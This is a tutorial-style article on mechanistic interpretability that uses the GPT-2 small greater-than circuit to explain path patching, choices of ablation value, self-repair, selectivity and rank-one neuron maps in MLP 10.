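# Explaining what the parts of a neural circuit do: neuron interventions and principal component analysis of component outputs

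## Circuits, components and the greater-than example

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of machine-learning research that explains a trained neural network's behaviour by examining the computation inside it. In much of this work, researchers first look for the parts of the network that produce a particular behaviour, such as completing a date in a sentence, and call that set of parts a circuit. They then try to work out what each part does. This second step is often harder, because a part can strongly affect the result without anyone knowing what it contributes.

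Two families of methods are used for that second step. One intervenes on neurons, the smallest units of the network, and observes how the output changes. The other applies principal component analysis (PCA) to the vectors that larger parts of the network produce, to find the directions along which those vectors vary most. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, used both on the same circuit, which makes their paper a convenient running example. They studied how GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter language model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes a span of years. They traced part of the computation to individual neurons, found with PCA that the circuit's internal vectors lie in order of the start year, and then saw little change when they removed that order. They chose GPT-2 small partly because it is tiny by current standards and some of the techniques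 take a lot of computation.

### A prediction as a sum of component outputs

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. GPT-2 small is a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. At each token position it keeps a running vector, the residual stream. This vector starts out as the embedding, a stored vector for the token at that position (plus information about where the position is). It then passes through 12 layers, each of which contains 12 attention heads and one multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Every head and every MLP reads the residual stream and adds a vector of its own to it. In what follows, a component is one head or one MLP layer, so GPT-2 small has 156 of them, and a component output is the vector that a component adds at one position. If $e$ is the embedding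 and $c_k$ the output of component $k$, the residual stream at the end of the network is

$$x = e + \sum_k c_k.$$

Nearly everything else depends on that sum. Because components only add their outputs to it, a researcher can remove one term, examine it alone, or replace it with another.

The two kinds of component do different work. An attention head moves information between positions. At position $q$ it assigns a weight $\alpha_{q,s}$ to every position $s$ up to and including its own, and its output is

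$$c_{\text{head}}(q) = \sum_s \alpha_{q,s}\, x_s W_V W_O,$$

where $W_V$ and $W_O$ are fixed matrices that the model learned in training. The weights come from comparing a "query" vector at $q$ with a "key" vector at each $s$; the vectors $x_s W_V$ that the head then copies across are its "values". An MLP has no access to other positions. It takes the residual stream at its own position, computes one number for each of its neurons (3,072 of them per layer in GPT-2 small), and uses those numbers to weight a stored set of vectors:

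$$c_{\text{MLP}}(x) = \sum_j a_j(x)\, w_j.$$

Here $a_j(x)$ is the activation of neuron $j$, a single number that depends on the input, and $w_j$ is the neuron's output vector, a fixed row of a weight matrix. The neuron's contribution is the product of the two. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, point out that heads and MLPs share this form because both compute a set of weights and use them to add up a set of vectors. In a head, the vectors come from other positions in the text, and in an MLP, they are part of the model's parameters.

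To turn the final residual stream into a prediction, the model applies layer normalisation, which rescales the vector to a standard size, and then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix. This matrix holds one vector $u_t$ for each token $t$ in the vocabulary, and the product gives each token a score, called its logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities.

### The greater-than task

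The example prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". A sensible next token is a two-digit number above 32. Hanna and colleagues generated similar sentences from the template "The <noun> lasted from the year XXYY to the year XX", using 120 nouns for things that have a duration (war, dynasty, pilgrimage) and start years YY from 02 to 98. GPT-2 splits most years into two tokens, so 1732 becomes "17" and "32", but it treats frequent years, such as multiples of 100 and years in the twentieth century, as one token. Hanna and colleagues left out these single-token years because their two-digit continuations would not have appeared in the training data.

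They scored the model in two ways. Write $p_y$ for the probability that the model assigns to the two-digit year $y$. The main metric is the probability difference,

$$\sum_{y > YY} p_y \;-\; \sum_{y \le YY} p_y,$$

which runs from −1 to 1. If a model put 85% of its probability on years after 32, 5% on years up to 32 and the rest on other tokens, it would score 80%. The other metric is cutoff sharpness,

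$$p_{YY+1} - p_{YY-1},$$

which for the example is the probability of 33 minus the probability of 31. It guards against a cheap solution. A model that always answered "99" would get a perfect probability difference on every prompt while paying no regard to the start year, and its cutoff sharpness would be zero almost everywhere.

On 10,000 prompts, GPT-2 small reached a probability difference of 81.7% (standard deviation 19.3%) and a cutoff sharpness of 6.0% (standard deviation 7.2%). Its most likely continuation was always a valid year. The probabilities jumped right after the start year and fell 15 to 20 years later, probably because wars and pilgrimages in the training text rarely last longer.

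Finding out which components respond to the start year requires a counterfactual input, a second prompt that differs as little as possible from the original but calls for a different answer. Hanna and colleagues replaced the last two digits of the start year with 01, so that the example becomes "The war lasted from the year 1701 to the year 17". On this prompt the model favours years above 01, including 02 to 32, which are wrong answers to the original prompt. Researchers still use the task. *Beyond Patching* (2026) includes it among its test tasks with the same 01 prompts, alongside a version about prices, and *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) uses the same probability difference to score models during training.

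### Ablation, patching and path patching

The simplest way to learn whether a component matters is to ablate it, that is, to replace its output with an uninformative value, such as zero or its average over many inputs, and see how far the score falls. Patching is more selective because it replaces the output with the value that the same component produces on a chosen counterfactual input. The 01 prompt differs from the original only in the start year, so patching a component with its 01 value removes only what depends on the start year. A component that makes two-digit numbers likely in general, and does so equally on both prompts, will show no effect even if it is indispensable. The resulting circuit therefore explains how the model responds to a change of start year, but not everything about how it completes the sentence.

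Ordinary patching has a drawback. If one changes the output of MLP 10, everything after MLP 10 sees the change too (layer numbers start at 0, so layer 11 is the last), and a drop in the score does not tell whether MLP 10 acted on the logits itself or supplied something that layer 11 needed. Path patching, which Hanna and colleagues take from earlier work by Wang and colleagues on the same model, separates the two. It goes as follows for the route from MLP 10 straight to the logits:

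1. Run the model on the original prompt and on the 01 prompt, and store all component outputs from both runs.
2. Rebuild the final residual stream from the original outputs, except for MLP 10, whose 01 output goes in instead. Layer 11 keeps the output that it had in the original run.
3. Compute the logits from this mixed sum and compare the probability difference with the original one.

The change in score is the direct effect of MLP 10, its influence on the output through its immediate connection alone. Patching the component everywhere, so that later components also recompute their outputs, gives the total effect. The indirect effect is the part that passes through those later components. The same method works for longer paths. To measure what layer 10's attention contributes through MLP 10, one feeds the attention's 01 output into MLP 10 only, recomputes MLP 10, and passes the new output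 to MLP 11 and the logits.

A model can be drawn as a graph whose nodes are its components, with an edge wherever one component's output enters another's input. A circuit is a small part of that graph that suffices for most of a given behaviour. Its edges show which components feed into which.

### The circuit

Hanna and colleagues searched backwards from the output, on a smaller set of 490 prompts. They patched each component's direct route to the logits, one at a time, and found that MLPs 8, 9, 10 and 11 mattered most, together with one attention head, a9.h1 (head 1 of layer 9). The MLPs act at the end of the sentence, several tokens after the start year. Since an MLP takes input only from its own position, some other component must bring the start year forward.

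So they patched the paths into the MLPs. MLP 11 relies mostly on the three MLPs before it, and MLP 10 on MLPs 8 and 9. MLP 9 relies on MLP 8 and the attention head a9.h1. MLP 8 relies on heads a8.h11, a8.h8, a7.h10, a6.h9, a5.h5 and a5.h1. The circuit consists of these seven heads and four MLPs, with connections from the heads to the MLPs, among the MLPs, and from all of them to the logits. Hanna, Liu and Variengien's poster for *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* lists an eighth head, a6.h1, which the paper includes only for a related task about number sequences.

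They then tested the circuit as a whole. In one experiment, they gave the 01 prompt to everything outside the circuit, and only the circuit's own connections carried the original prompt. The probability difference was 72.7%, about 89% of the full model's 81.7%, and the cutoff was slightly sharper than before (8%). Researchers call this kind of score faithfulness. In the reverse experiment, they gave the circuit the 01 prompt and the rest of the model the original, and the score fell to −36.6%. This tests completeness, because the score would have stayed high if the rest of the model had a second way to do the task. The score most likely fell below zero because the corrupted circuit still works, but with 01 as the start year. It raises the probability of years after 01, and for most prompts many of those come before the real start year.

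The researchers also tested other circuits of similar size in similar places. Circuits that broke the path from the input through some of the heads and some of the MLPs to the logits did badly, and circuits that shared more components with the original did better. In an appendix, the researchers extended the circuit back to the tokens. They found that the seven heads take their values at the start year's position mainly from MLPs 0 to 3 and three heads in layer 0. This longer circuit scores 71.5%, only slightly less than the shorter one.

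These results may depend on the particular counterfactual. Chen and colleagues re-examined the circuit with a method that uses no patching. It takes the logits of the valid years minus those of the invalid ones and attributes the difference backwards through the network, in proportion to what each component contributed. They used 100 prompts to check four of the original claims about which components feed which. For each claim, the highest-ranked member of the group that Hanna and colleagues had named was among the top four contributors, excluding layer 0 and the embedding. Not every member ranked that high. For MLP 8, head a5.h5 ranked second out of 60 candidates, while a8.h8 ranked 31st.

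This supports the overall layout reasonably well, but the exact list of heads only weakly. The low rank of a8.h8 does not refute the patching result, because a component's contribution is different from its causal effect. Chen and colleagues show this on another task, where the layer-0 components get high contribution scores whether or not the prompt contains the task. They behave like a constant that the model adds to everything. A component can also contribute little and still be the only one that changes when the start year changes.

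### First roles for the components

Identifying the heads that matter leaves open what they do, and Hanna and colleagues took their first evidence on this from attention patterns, the weights $\alpha_{q,s}$. At the end of the sentence, the circuit's heads attend to the position of the start year, which suggests that they retrieve that year.

An attention pattern alone is weak evidence that a head matters to the task, though, because heads with the same pattern can matter greatly in one model and very little in another. In the single-author preprint *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) tested three newer models with about a billion active parameters each, all of which give a valid year as their top answer 99.6% of the time. In each model, Xu picked the five heads that attend most selectively from the end of the sentence to the start year and replaced their outputs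 with averages. The share of valid top answers dropped by 69 percentage points in Pythia 1B, 4.6 points in OLMoE and 0.6 points in OLMo 1B. Replacing the outputs of five random heads from the same layers made no difference in any of the models.

In OLMo, the ablation reduced the gap between the average logits of valid and invalid years by 1.98, from about 5.0. The heads therefore contributed, but the remaining gap was large enough for the model to still answer correctly. This supports using a graded metric like the probability difference, and Hanna and colleagues recommend one because counting correct answers misses small shifts.

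To see what the heads contribute and not only where they attend, Hanna and colleagues used the logit lens, introduced in a 2020 post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. This technique multiplies a vector from inside the model by the unembedding matrix, as if the vector were the final residual stream, and shows which tokens score highest. For a component output $c_k$ and a token $t$, the score is the dot product $c_k \cdot u_t$. Repeating this for every start year and every two-digit output year gives a square grid, and the pattern in the grid suggests the component's role.

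For the heads, the pattern is a diagonal line. When the start year is 32, the head's output points towards the token "32" more strongly than towards any other token in the vocabulary. This is surprising because the heads help predict a later year, and 32 is a wrong answer. Hanna and colleagues conclude that the heads add a spike at the start year to the residual stream at the end of the sentence, where the MLPs can use it.

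The outputs of MLPs 9 and 10 favour the years after the start year, as one would hope, so the raised region fills the triangle above the diagonal. MLP 11 looks similar but raises only about the first 50 years after the start, which may cap the length of the event. MLP 8 does not fit this pattern because its grid has a diagonal but no triangle, even though path patching had put it in the circuit.

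The explanation lies in the difference between direct and indirect effects. The logit lens shows what a vector would do if it went straight to the output. A component that works by supplying later layers can be important and still look like nothing much through the lens. Hanna and colleagues patched the two kinds of route separately:

| Component | Logit-lens pattern | Performance lost, direct route | Performance lost, through later MLPs |
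|---|---|---|---|
| MLP 8 | diagonal at the start year | 14% | 39% |
| MLP 9 | years after the start year | 28% | 32% |
| MLP 10 | years after the start year | 56% | 16% |
| MLP 11 | roughly the first 50 years after it | (its only route) | none |

MLP 8 acts mainly through the layers above it. MLP 10 acts mostly on the output directly, which is why Hanna and colleagues later chose it for their work on single neurons. MLP 9 does both about equally, so its triangle describes perhaps half of what it does. The numbers show that MLP 8 supplies something to MLPs 9 to 11, but neither they nor the lens show what it is.

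There is also a technical objection to the logit lens. The model normalises the residual stream before it applies the unembedding matrix, and the plain lens skips that step. Normalisation divides by the spread of the whole vector, so what one component adds to a logit depends on what all the others have written. Chen and colleagues deal with this by keeping the scale at the value it had in the actual run. In their formula the contribution of component $k$ to token $t$ is

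$$I(c_k) = c_k \cdot d_t, \qquad d_t = \frac{w_{\text{LN}}}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(x) + \epsilon}} \odot (u_t - \bar{u}),$$

where $w_{\text{LN}}$ holds the learned weights of the normalisation, $\epsilon$ is a small constant, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\bar{u}$ is the average unembedding vector over the vocabulary. Subtracting the average matters because the softmax ignores any constant that all logits share; without it, a component could seem to promote a token while raising every other token just as much.

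Hanna and colleagues also checked their results by patching a component's direct route to the logits with the 01 prompt, letting the model normalise as usual, and subtracting the new logits from the original ones. The difference is the component's direct effect in real logit units. They show the comparison for neurons in MLP 10, where the patterns matched those of the lens in everything but magnitude, and they report that this method also reproduces their lens results for whole heads and MLPs. The lens measures everything a component writes, while the patched difference measures how that changes between the real start year and 01. Their agreement suggests that normalisation did not distort the lens results for this task, but this may not hold for other tasks.

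### Grades of claim

Some of the evidence so far comes from observing the model as it runs and some from intervening on it, and the two support different conclusions. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort such conclusions using the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung covers associations, where a certain activation goes along with a certain behaviour. The middle rung covers interventions, where changing the activation changes the behaviour, on average and under the conditions of the test. The top rung covers counterfactuals, which concern what the model would have output on one particular run, given the same prompt, if the activation had been different. Establishing this requires a model of what stays fixed while the activation changes, which patching alone does not provide. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the next rung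 up. Attention patterns, the logit lens and PCA belong on the lowest rung, and ablation and patching on the middle one.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that 47% to 54% used language from a higher rung than their evidence supported, depending on how strictly one reads stock phrases like "the circuit". In a typical case, a paper reports that a model "encodes" a property because a probe, a small classifier trained to predict that property from the model's activations, succeeds. The probe's success shows only that the property is recoverable from the activations. The figures are uncertain because language models did most of the annotation and agreed only moderately on how to grade the claims. They also cover only the wording of papers and don't assess whether the findings are right.

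For explaining a single node of a circuit it helps to cut the ladder differently, by what the explanation says about the node. Four grades of claim, which are not Joshi and colleagues' own division, cover most of what people write:

1. The node's output correlates with a variable, such as the start year.
2. The node affects the model's output.
3. The node carries the variable to the output.
4. The node computes the variable in a stated way.

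Many vectors in a deep network vary with the start year simply because it is in the prompt, so a correlation with the start year is easy to show and often uninformative. The heads' attention patterns, their diagonal in the logit lens, and the orderly arrangement of years in the PCA are all correlational evidence.

Showing that a node affects the output requires an intervention, and for this circuit the evidence is good. But an effect does not show which variable the node represents. Joshi and colleagues give the example of steering, where a researcher adds a vector to the model's activations and the model becomes, say, more polite. This shows that the vector can increase politeness, but not that the model uses it when it is polite without steering. An effect also does not show that a node is the only one that could do the job. Hanna and colleagues patched part of the model and then everything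 else, which tests both sufficiency and, in a practical sense, necessity, as Joshi and colleagues recommend. Whether another set of components would also have passed remains open.

The claim that a node carries a variable is stronger than the two weaker claims combined. Suppose a head's output varies with the start year in two ways, one visible and one obscure, and later layers use only the obscure one. The visible pattern then correlates with the year and the head affects the answer, but the visible pattern is not what carries the year. To show that a node carries a variable, one has to change the part of the vector that supposedly holds it and check that the output changes as the new value predicts. If the original start year is 32 and one puts in the value for 60, the cutoff should move to 60. The 01 patch provides part of this evidence for the seven heads. Its two prompts differ only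 in the start year, so some year-dependent part of the heads' output must matter, but the patch does not identify which part.

The most demanding claim about a node is that it computes something. Making that claim requires specifying the input, the result and the steps in between, precisely enough that the account could be proved wrong. Hanna and colleagues conclude that MLPs 9 to 11 compute greater-than. This has good support as a description of the layers' inputs and outputs, but they write that they "cannot provide a conclusive answer" on how the layers do it.

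The circuit's behaviour on other prompts does not settle whether it memorises answers or compares numbers. It handles price ranges as well as years, and GPT-2 small keeps 88.9% of its performance on them with everything else ablated. But when a sentence says that an event "ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", the model uses the same components to predict years after YY, although the event must have started before it ended. On "17YY is smaller than 17", which the circuit could solve, the model relies on other heads and MLPs and only repeats YY. Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism somewhere between memorisation and a general ability to compare numbers. An MLP that had stored a list of later years for each start year would produce the same triangle in the logit lens as one that compared two quantities, and patching its output with the 01 prompt would reduce performance equally.

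## Measuring which neurons matter

A researcher can replace a single neuron's term in the output of MLP 10, just as they would replace the output of a whole component. At this stage, the aim is only to find the neurons that affect the answer.

### Intervening on one neuron

An experiment on a single neuron involves five choices and a comparison:

1. Choose the neuron, say neuron $j$ of MLP 10.
2. Choose the token position. In the greater-than task it is the last one, because only there can MLP 10 act directly on the prediction.
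3. Choose the value $v$ that replaces the activation $a_j(x)$.
4. Choose the route, which decides whether the experiment measures the direct or the total effect.
5. Choose a metric, such as the probability difference.
6. Run the model with and without the replacement on many prompts, and compare the scores.

The neuron's output vector $w_j$ is fixed, so the replacement adds $(v - a_j(x))\,w_j$ to the residual stream. Along the direct route, and with the scale of the final normalisation held constant, the logit of token $t$ changes by

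$$(v - a_j(x))\; w_j \cdot d_t,$$

where $d_t$ is the adjusted unembedding vector from Chen and colleagues' formula. Suppose that the activation is 3, the replacement is 1, and $w_j \cdot d_t$ is 0.2 for the token "33". The logit of "33" then falls by 0.4. If the replacement also happened to be 3, nothing would change, however much the neuron normally contributes. The measured importance therefore depends on the choice of $v$ as well as on the neuron.

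### The replacement value

Five replacements are common. In the table, $X'$ is a prompt drawn at random from the task's prompts $D$, and $x'$ is the counterfactual input for $x$.

| Ablation | Value $v$ | What the change in score shows | When the model's state is unnatural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | the loss when the neuron adds nothing | when the neuron is rarely near zero |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}[a_j(X')]$ | the loss without the neuron's variation between prompts | when no prompt produces the average value |
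| Resample | $a_j(X')$ | the loss when the neuron has its value from an unrelated prompt | when that value conflicts with the other activations |
| Counterfactual | $a_j(x')$ | how much depends on the difference between the two prompts | in the same way, but only where the prompts differ |
| Optimal | $a^*$ | the smallest loss that any constant value can cause | when $a^*$ lies outside the neuron's usual range |

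The last of these comes from Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. They point out that a replacement can do damage in two ways. It can delete information about the prompt that later layers need, or it can insert false information, which they call spoofing. If one neuron signals a start year of 60 while the rest of the layer signals 32, the model may fail because of the contradiction, even if it could have managed without that neuron. To measure how much the model needs the neuron, one wants the damage from deletion alone. Li and Janson therefore use the constant that does the least harm,

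$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{X \sim D}\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(X;\, a_j = a),\; M(X)\big),$$

where $M(X)$ is the full model's prediction, $M(X;\, a_j = a)$ is its prediction with the activation set to $a$, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart they are.

No method that ignores the prompt when it picks a value can have a lower expected loss than the optimal constant. Even if the method picks values at random, its expected loss is an average over the losses of constants, and an average cannot be lower than its lowest member. Zero, mean and resample ablation delete the same information as optimal ablation, so any extra loss they cause must come from spoofing. Optimal ablation may still involve some spoofing, because every possible value may convey something to later layers.

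No formula gives $a^*$ directly, so finding it requires a search. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the mean over the task's prompts and runs gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps, stopping early if the loss on held-out prompts no longer improves. The search is easy for one neuron because $a^*$ is a single number.

Li and Janson compared the methods on the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, using indirect object identification, a task in which the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11% of the loss under zero ablation, 18% of that under resampling and 33% of that under mean ablation, so most of the loss measured by these older methods came from spoofing. Counterfactual ablation came much closer to optimal ablation, with a median ratio of 89%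 and a similar ranking of components (a rank correlation of 0.907). But its replacement values still carry information about the prompt, such as the century and the noun in the greater-than task.

These ratios may not hold for single neurons, because zero is an ordinary value for many of them but not for the output of a whole head. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* that setting a unit in an image classifier to its mean did more damage than setting it to zero. Zero may have been less disruptive because their networks used an activation function that turns every negative input into zero.

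A more recent proposal puts all these replacements on one scale. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, take a neuron's activations on a prompt and on its counterfactual, and define the dose of a replacement $v$ as

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}, \qquad m = \frac{a_j(x) + a_j(x')}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a_j(x') - a_j(x).$$

The original value has a dose of 1, the counterfactual value a dose of −1, and the midpoint, which favours neither prompt, a dose of 0. If a neuron's activation is 3 on the original prompt and 1 on the counterfactual, zero ablation has a dose of −2, which pushes the neuron well past the counterfactual value. If the two activations are swapped, the dose is +2, and zero ablation strengthens the signal it was supposed to remove. An average over many prompts mixes such cases in proportions the researcher doesn't control.

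### The neurons of MLP 10

Hanna and colleagues used the counterfactual value to test MLP 10's neurons one at a time. On each neuron's direct path to the logits, they replaced its activation with the one from the 01 prompt, then recorded the change in probability difference. Replacing most of the 3,072 neurons' activations hardly changed the difference. A few neurons had clear effects, and the summed contributions of the top ten form a rough version of greater-than. Testing every neuron is practical in a model this small, but in larger models researchers often estimate the effects from gradients first.

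The direct route holds layer 11 fixed, so no later layer can respond to the change and obscure it. The ranking therefore also omits whatever the neurons do through layer 11, which is the smaller part of MLP 10's effect.

The other feature is the 01 prompt. In an appendix, Hanna and colleagues show that one of the circuit's heads attends only weakly to the start year when the year is 01. A neuron might therefore rank high because it reacts to a faint start-year signal, rather than because it distinguishes 32 from 60. The fourth most important neuron may be an example. It raises the later years by a fairly constant amount whatever the start year, so a patch from another start year should change little. Yet the 01 patch has one of the largest effects in the layer. Repeating the experiment with a different counterfactual year, such as 50, would help settle this.

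### Redundancy

A neuron with almost no measured effect may still be doing something. It may work through a later layer that the experiment held fixed, or it may have the same activation on both prompts. It may also be one of several neurons that do the same job. Suppose three neurons each add 2 to the logit of the right answer, which needs more than 3 to beat its only rival:

| Neurons removed | Logit of the right answer | Top answer | Probability of the right answer |
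|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | right | 95% |
| 1 | 4 | right | 73% |
| 2 | 2 | wrong | 27% |
| 3 | 0 | wrong | 5% |

Removing any one of the three neurons leaves the top answer unchanged, so a metric that counts only correct top answers makes all three look unimportant, even though removing two changes the answer. A graded metric, such as the probability of the correct answer, falls when even one neuron is removed, but the sum of the individual effects still understates the effect of the group. Removing each neuron alone lowers the probability by 22 percentage points, for a total of 66, while removing all three together lowers it by 90.

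Researchers therefore also remove neurons in groups. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) studied a classifier that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. A unit in such a network is one learned filter, which plays a role similar to a neuron's. They repeatedly removed the unit whose loss most reduced accuracy on a chosen class. Averaged over classes, accuracy on the chosen class fell by about 28% after five removals and by more than 40% after ten. Removing randomly chosen units made a negligible difference. This greedy search can still miss a group like the one in the table if removing any single member does little harm.

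### Self-repair

After an ablation in the three-neuron example, the remaining neurons do exactly what they did before. In language models, later parts often change their outputs in a way that makes up for some of the loss, which is called self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied it in a model with 7 billion parameters that completed factual statements. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its outputs on other prompts, and found that a later attention layer often contributed more to the top answer than in the intact model. Some late MLPs normally lower the logit of the top answer, and after the ablation they lowered it less. At the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Earlier researchers had suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a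 network, but this model was trained without it.

Self-repair drives direct and total effects apart. One would expect the total effect of an ablation to be at least as large as the direct effect, because the damage can spread to later layers. With self-repair it is smaller. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define the gap as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

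where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit when everything downstream recomputes, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated part's own direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2 without it, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads in several model families on ordinary text and found self-repair for many heads in the later layers. It was usually incomplete, and it varied greatly from token to token, sometimes exceeding the head's original effect. They doubted that one mechanism could explain it.

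Part of it comes from the final normalisation and involves no response from any head or neuron. Removing a component usually shortens the residual stream, so the normalisation divides by a smaller number and everything that remains counts for more. If the divisor is $S$ before the ablation and $S'$ after it, and no other component changes, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

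If a logit is 15, the direct loss is 0.5 and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate, as a rough indication only, that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Zero ablation changes the scale most, and in one case it raised the correct logit even though the head had been helping.

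Individual neurons can also make up for part of a removed head's effect. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In the language model Llama-7B, on more than 40% of the tokens where one head mattered most, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of that head's effect. Different neurons do this on different prompts. For a head in a smaller model, Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens that Rushing and Nanda examined.

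The later neuron was already pushing against the head before the head was removed, so "repair" is a misleading word for this second process. Such opposition is common in intact models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer's vector tended to point partly against the one before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 would mean exact opposition). Scaling a layer's output up or down changed the next layer's correction roughly in proportion. GPT-2 does not show this pattern, so the pattern is unlikely to be a source of error in the greater-than results.

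Ahmad and colleagues argue that such standing opposition explains self-repair in general. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons per model that account for 53% to 57% of the verdict. They then moved these neurons in steps from their original to their counterfactual values and measured how much each of 81 later neurons and similar directions contributed to the verdict. A backup that switches on after damage should stay flat at first and then rise. A part that always opposes the signal should follow a straight line,

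$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda,$$

with a negative slope $\gamma_r$. Of the 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at intermediate doses fairly well.

The evidence is good for that task but does not cover self-repair in general. It comes from one kind of question and one token position, and Ahmad and colleagues selected the 81 directions because they promote or suppress words related to truth. The held-out doses lie between the fitted ones, so other smooth curves might fit equally well. The mixture of causes also varies between settings. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response here. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that removing ten attention heads from GPT-2 XL set off 0.97 logits of repair, of which 0.51 came from heads and MLPs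 outside the group already known to suppress answers. The 0.51 logits are a net change, so they do not separate true backups from other parts that were already opposing the answer.

It therefore helps to measure both a neuron's direct effect and its total effect. A large direct effect with a small total effect suggests compensation. A small direct effect with a large total effect suggests that the neuron works through later layers, as MLP 8 does. Neither number is the neuron's true importance. Finding a circuit often requires only a rough ranking of its parts, and Rushing and Nanda note that partial self-repair seldom changes this ranking much, because a few parts matter far more than the rest.

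### Large effects and controls

A large effect can also mislead. A neuron might have an activation of about 5 on every text, with an output vector that supplies a constant all later layers depend on. Setting the activation to zero would ruin the completion of years along with everything else, even though the neuron carries no information about the start year. Mean ablation and the 01 patch would barely change the activation, so neither would make the neuron look important. But they do not rule out every unspecific role, since a neuron that responds to any number in the sentence could show a large effect under both and still have little to do with comparing years.

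An off-task control addresses this problem by repeating the ablation on text that does not require the behaviour, such as ordinary prose or the sentence about Mary and John, and checking whether the model gets worse there too. Zhou and colleagues did something similar when they measured the damage for each class. Removing a unit that responds to beds mainly hurt accuracy on places where one expects a bed. Accuracy fell by 23% on youth hostels and by 15% on bedrooms, while the network's overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%.

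The other standard control is to ablate the same number of randomly chosen neurons from the same layer, repeated over many draws. Xu used random heads for this purpose in the year task. This test is easy to pass in MLP 10, since most neurons there have almost no effect. A stricter version draws only neurons with similar activations and output vectors of similar length, so that the random ablation disturbs the residual stream as much as the real one. Measuring the chosen neurons again on new prompts also helps, because the top few out of 3,072 will rank high partly by chance.

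### Selectivity and importance

Before ablation became routine, researchers often judged a neuron by what activates it. A neuron that responds only to pictures of dogs seems likely to matter for recognising dogs. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues tested this assumption in image classifiers. They scored each unit with a selectivity index,

$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}},$$

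where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and $\mu_{-\max}$ its average over all other classes. A unit that averages 8 for dogs and 2 for everything else scores 0.6. They then set units to zero and measured how much the network's loss rose. In a network that reads handwritten digits, selectivity and damage were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.095. In one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Morcos and colleagues concluded that a network may not need selective units to perform well.

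Zhou and colleagues replied the same year that the result was correct but depended on the metric. They also found that removing selective units reduced overall accuracy only slightly, but the more selective a unit was, the more its removal reduced accuracy on the class it affected most. Removing a waterfall unit, for example, cut accuracy on waterfalls by 50%, which hardly shows in an average over 365 classes. For the same reason, a researcher who measured a year neuron by the model's average loss on general text would probably overlook it.

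Other replies conflicted, and *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) attributes this to the fact that they all removed one unit at a time. Some researchers who removed many units in sequence found that selectivity was beneficial after all, which suggests that redundancy had hidden its role. In another study, removing a selective unit did not always hurt performance on the class it responded to, and gains on other classes could offset the loss. Ablation can show what a trained network relies on, but not whether the network had to develop selective units, because a network trained without them might have learned the task another way.

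## Working out what an important neuron contributes

Path patching identified a few neurons in MLP 10 that matter to the greater-than task, but it didn't show what they do. A neuron's contribution is its activation times its output vector, so we need to know when the neuron is active and what it adds to the residual stream. For the year prompts, one table can show both.

### The map of a single neuron

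Let $a_j(s)$ be the activation of neuron $j$ at the end of the sentence when the start year is $s$. Let $b_j(t) = w_j \cdot u_t$ be the logit-lens score that its output vector gives to the end year $t$. The neuron then contributes

$$M_j(s,t) = a_j(s)\, b_j(t), \qquad \text{or} \qquad M_j = a_j\, b_j^{\top}.$$

An outer product is a table made by multiplying every number in one list by every number in another. Hanna and colleagues used outer products to draw the maps of MLP 10's neurons, with one row for each start year and one column for each end year.

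Each row of the map is the same list $b_j$ multiplied by a single number, so the map has rank one. The rank of a table is the largest number of its rows that are independent, meaning that you can't make any of them by scaling and adding the others.

A neuron with a positive activation therefore ranks the end years in the same order, whatever the start year. If its effect jumps between "49" and "50", the jump stays there for every start year, and a change in activation only changes its size. A negative activation would reverse the order, but activations in GPT-2 never fall below about −0.17. Hanna and colleagues conclude that no single neuron can compute the greater-than task, because the task needs a cutoff that moves with the start year.

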